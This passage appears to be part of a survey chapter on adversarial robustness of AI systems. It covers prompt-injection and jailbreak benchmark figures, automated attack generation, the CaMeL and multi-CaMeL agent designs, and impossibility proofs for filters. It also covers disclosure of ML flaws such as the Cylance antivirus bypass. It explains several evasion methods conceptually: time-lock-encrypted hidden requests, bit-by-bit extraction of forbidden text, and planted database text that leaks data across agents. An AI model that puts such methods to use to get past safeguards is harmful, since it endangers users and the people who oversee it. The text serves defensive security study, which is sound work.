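Prompt injection often has a clearer goal, since a tester can check whether the agent sent the email, but it is still hard to solve. To train a model against the worst possible attack, a defender first has to find that attack. With images, the gradient shows how to adjust every pixel, but text consists of separate tokens that can't be changed by tiny amounts, so gradients give much poorer guidance. An agent may also take many steps, and researchers often can't see the ones in between. Defenders therefore train mainly on attacks they already know.

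Rando and colleagues add that the best attacks on language models often come from human experts, whereas the best attacks on images came from programs. This claim soon became outdated. OpenAI has trained a language model, GPT-Red, to attack other models. In a prompt-injection test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Defenders can now search for attacks automatically, but they still can't be sure that the search finds the worst one.

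Evaluation is difficult even when the goal sounds simple. In unlearning, for example, researchers try to make a model forget something. They originally wanted to remove the influence of a single training example, and exact methods for this exist. Developers now want to remove whole subjects, such as bioweapons, while keeping what the model knows about virology. A model that no longer answers questions about a subject may still contain the knowledge. The obvious test is to compare it with a model that never saw the material, but training one is very expensive.

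Jailbreak tests have a different weakness, because they usually rely on another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. The judge makes mistakes, and attackers may be able to fool it. A defence that uses a similar model as a filter can get an almost perfect score simply because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a team that tries to repeat an experiment may be testing a different version.

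### Objections to the position paper

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their view, including that the problems look harder only because researchers have finally turned to the real ones. Everybody knew that tiny changes to images were a stand-in for them, and Gilmer and colleagues had complained about this in 2018. Rando and colleagues accept part of this objection. They agree that it is useful to show that a model can cause obvious harm, even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. But for scientific understanding, they prefer narrow problems on which researchers can measure progress, such as studying only jailbreaks that add an opening of fixed length to a request. They think that if researchers can't solve a carefully limited problem, there is little hope of solving the general one.

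It might also be easier to prevent jailbreaks than to classify images correctly. An image classifier has to recognise guacamole and must never label a cat as guacamole, whereas a language model only has to never explain how to make explosives. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, some of which look innocent. Some researchers try to detect forbidden behaviour from the model's internal activity, regardless of the user's wording. Similar methods seemed able to detect adversarial images until Carlini and Wagner evaded them.

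A more practical objection is that companies don't need a robust model if enough safeguards surround it. Rando and colleagues agree that such safeguards have clearly protected users. But they worry that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test, and that keeping researchers out has led to serious breaches in the past. This is a good argument against secrecy but not against safeguards, since a company could publish how its safeguards work or give testers access to them.

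The last objection is that newer models are clearly harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues reply by distinguishing average-case progress from worst-case security. A model that fails on one attempt in a thousand instead of one in ten is a hundred times better on average. But an attacker who wants instructions for a weapon needs to succeed only once, and can still get through by trying repeatedly, as with the spam filter that was 99.9% accurate.

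Tests of published defences support their caution. *The Attacker Moves Second*, from October 2025, tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success for most of the twelve, but the new attacks defeated most of them more than 90% of the time.

Still, the paper's title claims more than its text does. Rando and colleagues concede that average-case security may be improving, and write that worst-case security has "barely improved". If security depends on how much effort an attack takes, the average-case improvement counts too.

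### What the NCSC and OpenAI concluded in 2025

In December 2025, a government agency and a leading developer both wrote that prompt injection may have no complete solution. David C wrote for the NCSC that it may never be "totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be. A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into misusing them. Programmers can normally fix one, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable".

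The resulting advice is to reduce the chance of an attack and limit the damage. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do without a language model for that task. When a model reads text from an outsider, it should have no more privileges than the outsider, so an agent that reads email from strangers should have no access to sensitive tools. Organisations should also log what the agent does, because attackers usually need several tries and the failed ones may expose them. David C warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether.

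The post also argues that the problem is urgent because companies are now adding language models to most of their software and could repeat the history of SQL injection. That attack first appeared in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when databases were already part of countless websites whose designers had not considered it. It became rare only after a decade of break-ins, once safer defaults were in place. Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query.

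Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in a post on its Atlas browser that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the attack makes firm guarantees difficult. This is fairly strong evidence, since OpenAI sells the agents in question and has no obvious reason to exaggerate their weaknesses.

OpenAI puts more faith than the NCSC in finding and fixing attacks quickly. It trains a language model to attack the browser agent, lets it try each attack in a simulator, and then trains the agent to resist whatever worked. The company has advantages that outsiders lack, including access to the agent's private reasoning and a great deal of computing power. It hopes to find attacks before criminals do and to keep making them harder and more expensive to carry out. It also asks users to limit the damage, for example by leaving the agent logged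 out of accounts it doesn't need and giving it narrow tasks.

### A year of better figures

Developers have since reported large improvements. The table gives some of the figures they published in 2026. VentureBeat reported the figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and The Decoder reported those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported the figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cross reported those for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

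| Model | Prompt-injection test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, with safeguards | 0.5% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in outside material | 3.77% of attempts |
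| GPT-6 Sol | Instructions hidden in outside material | 2.87% of attempts |

Models have become more robust, though the attack success rate on Gray Swan's test was still 5.5% after 15 attempts for Opus 4.8. Anthropic later described another model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on an external test of this kind. But much of the protection comes from outside the model. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts on the Opus 4.8 browser agent succeeded when the model reasoned before acting. This supports the people who told Rando and colleagues that safeguards might be enough.

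The rows are not comparable. The 3.77% rate is per attempt, while the 2.0% rate is after 15 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker would have a 44% chance of at least one success in 15. The tests also use different attacks, and OpenAI's come from GPT-Red, which may be a more capable attacker than the others.

In practice, attempts aren't independent. Without safeguards, a single attack on Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, eight independent attempts would have a 79% chance of at least one success, but the measured rate reached 78.6% only by the 200th attempt. Presumably the model is nearly immune in some situations and easy to fool in others. Attackers will look for the situations where it is easy to fool, and the average success rate is a poor measure of the risk there.

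If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, finding no successful attack against Opus 5 would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in a passage added a few days after publication, similarly warns that observing no failures in the company's alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

New models can also be less secure than old ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI's statement that it changed how both of these November models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". A vulnerability in ordinary software can also return by accident, but a programmer can test for that specific bug. Retraining a language model may change its response to many attacks at once.

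### When a larger collection of attacks trains a weaker agent

OpenAI's method depends on turning successful attacks into better training. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reported that finding more attacks does not necessarily produce a safer agent. It compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small language model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

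The researchers then trained separate copies of the model on each collection, and did the same with a second model, Llama-8B. Some copies learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker. Others learned by imitating recorded examples of correct behaviour. The researchers tested every copy with three kinds of attack that had not appeared in its training. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked.

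| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |

PISmith's collection was larger in every row and gave the worse result in three of four, but most of the differences are only one or two tasks. For Llama-8B, the two collections were almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks, so those rows are weak evidence about the effect of size. The finding therefore depends mainly on the first row. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers had also picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them. The collections came from different tools, so the experiment does not show that adding attacks to a given collection does harm.

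The proposed explanation is convincing, though. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it earns reward by repeating it on task after task. Both tools have a mechanism to encourage variety, but it measures wording, so a tool can satisfy it by rephrasing the same trick. The agent then learns to resist thousands of versions of a few tricks. Mądry and colleagues saw something similar in 2017, when a network trained only on one-step attacks learned to resist those but not stronger ones.

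To check this, He and colleagues sorted the attacks by the trick they used and measured how well each collection accounted for a separate set of attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped rising early. The researchers' own tool, PIPETTE, which gets an extra reward for a working attack that uses a new trick, reached about 0.6.

Agents trained with PIPETTE's attacks and a more precise training method resisted almost all ready-made attacks, but attackers who could revise their attempts about 250 times still hijacked up to 10% of the 40 tasks. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%. The standard methods had made agents much worse at ordinary tasks. Llama-8B, for instance, completed only 15.46% after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, down from 40.21%. He and colleagues suspect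 that agents trained in this way learn to give up whenever they see anything resembling an instruction.

If a company reports that it trained an agent on ten thousand successful attacks, readers can't tell from that number whether the attacks exploited ten thousand different weaknesses or only a handful.

### Designs that expect the model to be fooled

All these defences try to make the model harder to fool. Other designers assume that an attacker will sometimes fool it, so they limit what can happen next, as the Microsoft team recommended. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between two language models.

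Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how CaMeL works. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the outside material, and writes a short program that sets out every step of the task. A quarantined model reads the outside material but has no tools. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and is the only part that can use the tools.

Suppose a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in a group chat. The privileged model writes a plan with three steps:

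1. Read the messages in the chat.
2. Have the quarantined model find Bob's address in them.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

An attacker who can write in the chat may fool the quarantined model completely, but can only change the result of step 2, perhaps by getting the model to return a different address. The plan was complete before either model read the chat, and the interpreter will not add a step that forwards the user's files.

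As a separate protection against that, CaMeL's interpreter labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. Anything calculated from the data inherits the label. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against policies, small programs that allow or block the action. A policy might block sending private data to anyone who has no right to read it.

This design provides a guarantee about the agent's actions that training can't, which Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call control-flow integrity. Outside material can influence which of the planned branches the program takes, but it can't add a new one. If the plan is to pay an invoice only when it is overdue, an attacker might make the invoice look overdue, but can't make the agent delete the user's files. The guarantee holds however clever the attack is, because it depends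 on the interpreter and not on the models' judgement. In effect, CaMeL separates instructions from data as a parameterised query does, but enforces the separation outside the model because no one can build it into the model itself.

CaMeL is also a partial answer to Rando and colleagues, who saw little hope for the general problem while narrow versions remain unsolved. It makes some attacks impossible without making either model more robust.

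### What the guarantee costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks for agents, with task performance comparable to other agents'. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise describe the loss in task performance as comparatively modest.

The agent can do less because the privileged model has to plan without seeing the material. It can plan to summarise a letter, but not to "do whatever the letter asks", because the necessary steps depend on what the letter contains. Some of this limitation is probably unavoidable, since an attacker could exploit any agent that took such open-ended orders from a letter.

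Policies have drawbacks too. One policy in *CaMeLoT* forbids direct messages to an address that comes from an untrusted source. It would stop the attacker in the group chat, but it would also block the message when the address really is Bob's. The user could approve the address by hand, but this takes time and works only if the user reads it carefully. Somebody also has to write the policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments without policies because any selection would have been arbitrary and the results would have depended on it.

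CaMeL's policies each check a single action as it happens, so they can't easily express rules about a whole task. A security team might, for example, require an agent to resolve or pass on every incident ticket it opens before it finishes. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore added a step that converts the plan into a formal model and checks it against such rules before the agent does anything. If the plan breaks a rule, the privileged model gets a description of the problem and tries again. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

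### Secure agents in an insecure system

Companies increasingly use several agents together, with one giving orders to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that such a system can fail even if CaMeL protects every agent in it. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent asked a second agent for information about job applicants, then told a third to send a summary to a colleague. The system sent the summary, but because an attacker had planted text in the applicant database, it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

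The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as untrusted data. But the coordinator put the summary into its order to the third agent, which treated the whole order as coming from its user. The label marking the text as untrusted did not carry over from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, this weakness exists in every system of this type that has more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data.

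Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. They tested it with five language models on an extended version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. It also reduced the number of tasks completed, but only modestly for the most capable models.

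The 0.2% illustrates the gap between average and worst cases. On the test results alone, separate protection looked almost perfect, but an attacker who understood the design could get past it.

CaMeL is also not designed to stop some attacks. An attacker who writes a document can still distort the summary that the user reads, because producing a false summary requires no extra action. CaMeL's design also assumes that the user is trustworthy, so it offers no protection against jailbreaks, where the forbidden text is itself the harm, as with spam. To prevent jailbreaks, developers still depend on the model's refusals and on filters for its inputs and outputs.

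## 2023 to 2026: proofs that filters cannot stop every harmful prompt

Filters are separate programs that check prompts before they reach a language model, or answers before they reach the user, and block those that break the developer's rules. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains that filters are appealing because updating one after someone finds a new jailbreak costs a company much less than retraining the model. Since 2023, several researchers have tried to prove that no filter can stop every harmful prompt. Their results, like the theorems about classifiers, depend heavily on their assumptions.

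### What a program will do

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with filters that judge a text by its meaning. Language models can write programs, and a developer may want to block any that would act as malware. No algorithm can do this perfectly, because Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour.

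Suppose a filter could always determine whether a program will ever delete the user's files. For any calculation that might run forever, someone could write a program that does the calculation and then deletes the files. The program would delete the files only if the calculation finished, so the filter could also be used to determine whether the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every calculation, so no such filter can exist.

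Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply in practice, because real computers have limited memory and real prompts have limited length. They point instead to virus detection, where malware authors have long evaded detectors. The comparison is fair, but it is evidence from experience rather than proof. The theorem also covers only programs and similar instructions, so it doesn't show that a bomb recipe in plain English is hard to recognise.

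Their next argument does apply to texts of limited length. A user can ask the model to write its answer in a secret code, and the coded answer is as harmful as the original to anyone who can decode it. Any text could be the coded form of a forbidden one, and a filter that checks only the answer cannot determine which codes the user knows, so it must allow every answer or block them all.

The argument assumes that users can know any code, including one that turns a particular bomb recipe into a particular poem about the sea. Someone who doesn't have the recipe can't design that code in advance. Simple codes produce gibberish, which a filter can block, although more elaborate ones can produce ordinary-looking text. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the argument doesn't cover a filter that sees both the user's request and the answer.

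Even a filter that judges each text correctly can miss harm spread over several texts. Ransomware, for example, locks a victim's files and demands payment, but many of its parts have legitimate uses. A user could request them in separate conversations and combine them. Even if the filter allows the model to answer only "yes" or "no", the user can ask whether the first binary digit of a forbidden text is a 1, then ask about the second, and so on. At eight digits per character, a text of 1,000 characters takes 8,000 questions.

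The user has to know how the parts fit together, though. Someone who can assemble a recipe from single letters already has the recipe, so splitting a request helps most when the user can combine the parts but would struggle to make them. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat filtering as a security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring. Monitoring seems particularly relevant here, since 8,000 odd questions from one account are easier to notice than a single one.

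### A message the filter has no time to read

Filters usually have far less computing power than the models they protect, because a filter as large as the model would roughly double the cost of each answer. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference can make it impossible for a filter to stop every harmful prompt. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of calculation to solve, even with many computers.

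In the best-known version, from 1996, the maker multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number r. The solution is the remainder when n divides

r^(2^t)

Someone who knows only n and r has to square r, take the remainder, square that, and so on, t times in a row. The maker can take a shortcut by subtracting a multiple of (p − 1)(q − 1) from the exponent, which doesn't change the answer.

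If p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n is 77. The solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and t in the billions, the maker still finishes almost at once, while the solver has billions of squarings to do. Nobody knows a faster way without the primes, and the proof assumes that there isn't one.

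The puzzle's solution can serve as the key to an encrypted message. Ball and colleagues start with any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. They then build a second source whose prompts look just as innocent but hide an encrypted harmful request in the random choices behind their wording. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't tell the two sources apart. If it lets nearly all the innocent prompts through, as the theorem requires, it must let nearly all the others through too. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, so it finds the request and obeys it.

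However, the proof uses a strange model that searches each prompt for a hidden puzzle, solves any it finds, and follows the instructions inside. Ball and colleagues admit that it "may exhibit contrived behavior". They prove that such a model can exist, which is much weaker than proving that every model can be attacked this way. Quanta Magazine goes further than the theorem when it reports that the results should hold for any filter-based system.

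The researchers reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. In 2016, a thief stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had seemed like a theoretical edge case. Quanta Magazine describes a later test, inspired by this work, in which researchers exploited the same gap in computing power to get forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots. The test shows that the gap matters for ordinary models. A somewhat stronger filter might have stopped that attack, but the theorem covers every filter that is much faster than the model.

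Ball and colleagues prove that if the model and the malicious user share a secret key, even a filter with more computing power than the model can't detect the harmful prompts, as long as the filter can't break standard cryptography. This result matters most to someone who doesn't trust the model's maker, like the bank with the backdoored loan classifier. Shafi Goldwasser worked on both this paper and the one on backdoors.

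A filter on the model's answers might still help. If the hidden request is for a bomb recipe and the model writes one in plain English, the filter can block it without knowing what the user asked. Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filtering answers, but it concerns harm that is difficult to recognise, which they define so that recognising it means solving a time-lock puzzle. A hidden request could also ask for a coded answer, which brings back the problem Glukhov and colleagues described.

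### A theorem about the length of programs

Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, thought that earlier results depended on assumptions that might not hold in practice. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Vassilev tried to prove a limit by assuming only that AI systems work by computation. The final version appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

The theorem concerns a checker, C, which receives a statement T and a proposed proof p. C(T, p) equals 1 if T is true and p is a proof of it that the checker can verify. The theorem says that for any checker of statements about forbidden prompts, there is a true statement T such that

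C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

In other words, there is always a truth that the checker can't verify. Vassilev concludes from this that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy".

The proof adapts an argument that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Chaitin's argument is a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which says that no consistent set of rules that a machine could list can prove every truth of arithmetic. The proof has four steps:

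1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless words to one produces a longer one.
2. Choose a large number n. For a forbidden prompt x, let T be the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. T is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker can verify T for some x. A search program could then try every forbidden prompt with every possible proof until the checker accepts one, and output that prompt.
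4. This search program is short, because n appears in it only once. If n is a million, writing it down takes 20 bits, and the rest of the program might take 50,000. A program of 50,020 bits would then output a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. This is impossible, so the checker can never verify T for any x.

### Does a harmful prompt get through?

The statement that the checker can't verify is about how long a program must be to output x, not whether x violates the policy. A filter can block x without determining that length. Vassilev gives "x is an adversarial prompt" as an example of a statement that a checker might examine, but the proof uses the one about program length.

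Suppose the policy forbids any prompt that contains the word "bomb". A simple filter can enforce it by searching for the word. There are infinitely many such prompts, and for nearly all of them no checker can establish that the shortest program that outputs the prompt is longer than a million bits. The theorem is true for this policy even though the filter blocks every forbidden prompt.

A filter that blocks every prompt is also a counterexample, whatever the policy. The theorem applies to its checker, but no prompt can evade the filter. So the existence of an unverifiable truth doesn't imply that some harmful prompt gets through. The paper also takes x from the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so by the paper's own definition x does not get through.

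The third step also has a problem. The search program must list every forbidden prompt up to a given length. A program that can do this can also recognise any forbidden prompt by checking whether it is on the list. As written, the proof therefore assumes that a perfect filter is possible. Searching through all strings would avoid this, but then the contradiction would not depend on the policy, and the same argument would apply to harmless prompts, such as those about the weather.

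Vassilev's second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. In one case of its proof, short programs can output every forbidden prompt, so the statement about length is false. The paper counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker doesn't verify this false statement, but the theorem requires a true one. The length limit also makes the number of forbidden prompts finite, so a filter could in principle check a complete list of them and never be wrong. The list would be far too long to write, but that is a practical obstacle unrelated to Gödel's work.

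Every useful filter may still let some harmful prompt through. The many broken defences are good evidence for this, but the theorem adds none. Press coverage mostly repeated the theorem's conclusion. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, for instance, reported it as proved without examining the argument. No published criticism of the proof or reply from Vassilev seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

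### Counting false alarms

Any filter can miss fewer harmful texts by blocking more of everything, so a useful theorem has to account for false alarms. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) account for them in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, which covers filters on a model's answers. They call a filter sound if it blocks every forbidden text, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both.

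Suppose a model can produce any text. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact filter exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. If no algorithm can, every filter that blocks all forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones, and every filter that passes all permitted texts also passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

An exact filter would be an algorithm that decides which texts are forbidden. If a filter made only a finite number of mistakes, a programmer could in principle make it exact by adding a list of corrections. So where no exact filter exists, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) has a similar result for guardrails that check programs before an agent runs them.

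Amer and colleagues apply their theorems to several kinds of policy:

| What the policy forbids | Can a filter or monitor enforce it exactly? |
|---|---|
| Texts containing phrases from a fixed list | Yes |
| False statements of arithmetic | No |
| Programs that would take a harmful action | No |
| Any set of texts, if answers have a maximum length | Yes in principle, but there is no general method for building the filter |
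| Harmful actions, stopped as a program attempts them | Yes, if a monitor sees every action and can stop it |

The last row supports designs like CaMeL, which check an agent's actions instead of trying to judge every text it reads.

A filter that makes infinitely many mistakes can still rarely err in practice. Some finite collection of texts accounts for more than 99.9% of what a model writes. A filter could pass the permitted texts in this collection and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden text, and it would block a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Such a filter exists for every policy, although nobody has a general way to build it.

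The theorem also doesn't settle whether a filter could block every bomb recipe. Amer and colleagues prove that no exact filter can identify all messages that lead a reader to do harm, but the reader in their proof carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They say the theorem is not about persuading people. To settle this for an ordinary policy against dangerous instructions, someone would first have to define precisely which texts are dangerous, and Rando and colleagues pointed out that nobody has done so.

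### NIST's advice

In a news release on June 9, 2026, NIST used Vassilev's proof to argue that organisations should stop treating AI security as something they can finish. The release quotes Vassilev: "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". Taken literally, this is false, because a single guardrail that blocks every prompt would also block every adversarial one.

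The advice itself is sensible. NIST recommends that red teams, who attack a system to find its faults, search constantly for new harmful prompts, and that developers keep updating their guardrails against what the teams find. It also recommends that developers plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can spend.

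None of this advice depends on the theorem, because a company should plan for recovery if its current filter might fail, even if a perfect filter is possible in theory. The NCSC and OpenAI had already given much of the same advice in December 2025, based on how language models work and how people attack them. Help Net Security reports that Nancy Wang, 1Password's chief technology officer, recommended in March 2026 that companies run a set of attacks automatically whenever they change a model or prompt.

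The theorem also can't show that updates help, because it applies equally to a filter that changes every day and one that never changes. If it really proved that some prompt gets through, it would prove this for both. Vassilev argues separately that prompts that got past the old rules may fail against the new ones. That is plausible, and attacks did succeed less often against the newer models of 2026, but his argument concerns how hard attacks are to find, which the proof doesn't address.

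Only Ball and colleagues' proof deals with how much effort an attack takes, and it isn't encouraging for NIST's aim. Making a time-lock puzzle takes little computation, and updating a fast filter wouldn't increase that amount. This applies only to models like the one in their proof, but ordinary attacks may also take less effort than they seem to. NIST quotes Vassilev's warning that once hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it in another before long. Attackers can therefore reuse the work of finding one weakness against many targets.

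Whether constant updating is worth the money depends on numbers that no impossibility theorem supplies. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound on the expected loss each time someone uses a system:

α · σ · λ

Here α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ is the chance that the attack succeeds, and λ is the smallest loss from a successful attack. If one use in 10,000 is an attack, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $5 per use. Updates that cut the success rate to 1% would lower this bound to $1, whether or not a perfect filter could exist.

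## 2019 onward: reporting flaws that may have no fix

Developers can only guard against weaknesses that somebody has found. In ordinary software, outsiders find many of them and report them through coordinated disclosure. From 2019, the organisations that run this system also had to handle reports of flaws in machine learning models, and those flaws often have no patch.

### An antivirus program and a video game

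In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Sydney firm Skylight Cyber announced a way to get almost any malicious program past Cylance's antivirus product, which uses a neural network to detect them. They copied strings of text from an online game and added them to the end of the malicious file, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Spammers had done much the same when they padded advertisements with innocent words.

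CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988, published a note on the case two weeks later. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that the attack succeeded with about 85% of the malicious files tested. Cylance measured a 50% success rate in its own tests. At either rate, the attack takes little effort, since the attacker doesn't have to rewrite the malware and can try again with another file.

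The disclosure was only partly coordinated. Loeb (2019) pointed out in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that Skylight had not told Cylance before publishing. However, Skylight kept the name of the game secret so that Cylance could act first. Cylance released a patch three days after the announcement. Skylight released some of the withheld material on September 7, according to an update to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019).

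The patch removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering, and trained the model to detect when a few features had too much influence. Cylance called the vulnerability "fully remediated", but CERT/CC disagreed. It expected the patch to stop the published strings from working and make similar attacks harder to find, but thought attackers could almost certainly still evade detection by manipulating the remaining features. It advised customers to add other protection, such as scanning files at the mail server.

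CERT/CC based this judgement mainly on attacks on image recognition. It knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would restrict an attacker. The PDF experiments of 2013 offered some evidence, since adding keywords was enough to evade every type of detector tested.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, passed the warning on to administrators in *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019). But the flaw never received a CVE number, which most security teams rely on to track what they have to fix.

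### The first CVE for a model

A less serious flaw, in Proofpoint's email filter, did get a CVE identifier. The filter wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it checked. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) explains that an attacker could collect these scores, train a copy of the filter on them, and study the copy to write malicious emails that the real filter would score favourably. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 3.7 out of 10, or "low", in *CVE-2019-20634* (2020).

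Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, call this the first CVE for a problem caused by a machine learning model. There may have been an earlier one. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, mention CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's Face ID. Apple fixed it by improving its models but released no details.

It seems odd that Proofpoint's flaw got a number when Cylance's did not. Cattell and colleagues say the disclosure system had no precedents for judging such cases. One plausible explanation is that Proofpoint could remove something specific from its product, the scores. Withholding them makes the filter harder to copy but leaves its mistakes in place, and spammers can still look for those mistakes as Lowd and Meek's did, by checking whether a message arrived.

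### A vulnerability in every neural network

On March 19, 2020, eleven days before the Proofpoint entry, CERT/CC published VU#425163, a note covering all neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method, rather than a particular product. CERT/CC wrote that an attacker who can interact with such a network can always fool it, although the effort in known cases ranged from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time.

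The note defines the flaw mathematically. If a network f gives an input x the label y, an attacker can find another input x' such that

|x' − x| < ε and f(x') = y'

where y' is any other label and ε is "some arbitrary" limit on the change.

A more defensible version of this claim is that attackers had found such inputs within a small ε for nearly every network they had seriously examined. The original claim is false if ε can be as small as anyone likes. In nearly all networks the scores change continuously with the input, so a small enough change won't alter a label with a clear lead. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had already calculated safe distances for smoothed versions of networks trained by gradient descent. If ε can be as large as necessary, the claim is almost trivial, because the attacker can swap one picture for another.

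CERT/CC also attributes the flaw to gradient descent, which is doubtful. Naive Bayes spam filters learn by counting words, without gradient descent, and spammers fooled them too. Ilyas and colleagues trace much of the weakness to patterns in the data, which a model trained by another method might also learn.

The practical parts of the note are more careful. They give examples of possible harm: altered recordings that a speech recogniser transcribes as the attacker's chosen words, spectacle frames that make a face recogniser misidentify the wearer, and stickers on a test track that made a Tesla change lanes. CERT/CC knew of no "specific practical solution". It recommended adversarial training and other protections around the model. It also warned that cleaning up inputs or obscuring the gradient doesn't work against an informed attacker, and cited a study by Tramèr and colleagues of thirteen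 broken defences. That study was a month old, so the result had reached system administrators unusually fast for academic work.

The administrators couldn't do much with the note, though. It was generic, so CERT/CC named no vendors and notified none. Companies rarely disclose how they train their models, so a reader couldn't easily tell which products were affected. The severity score is 0 only because all the fields that determine it are blank, as they are in the Cylance note, so it doesn't show that the flaw is harmless.

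### Zero or ten

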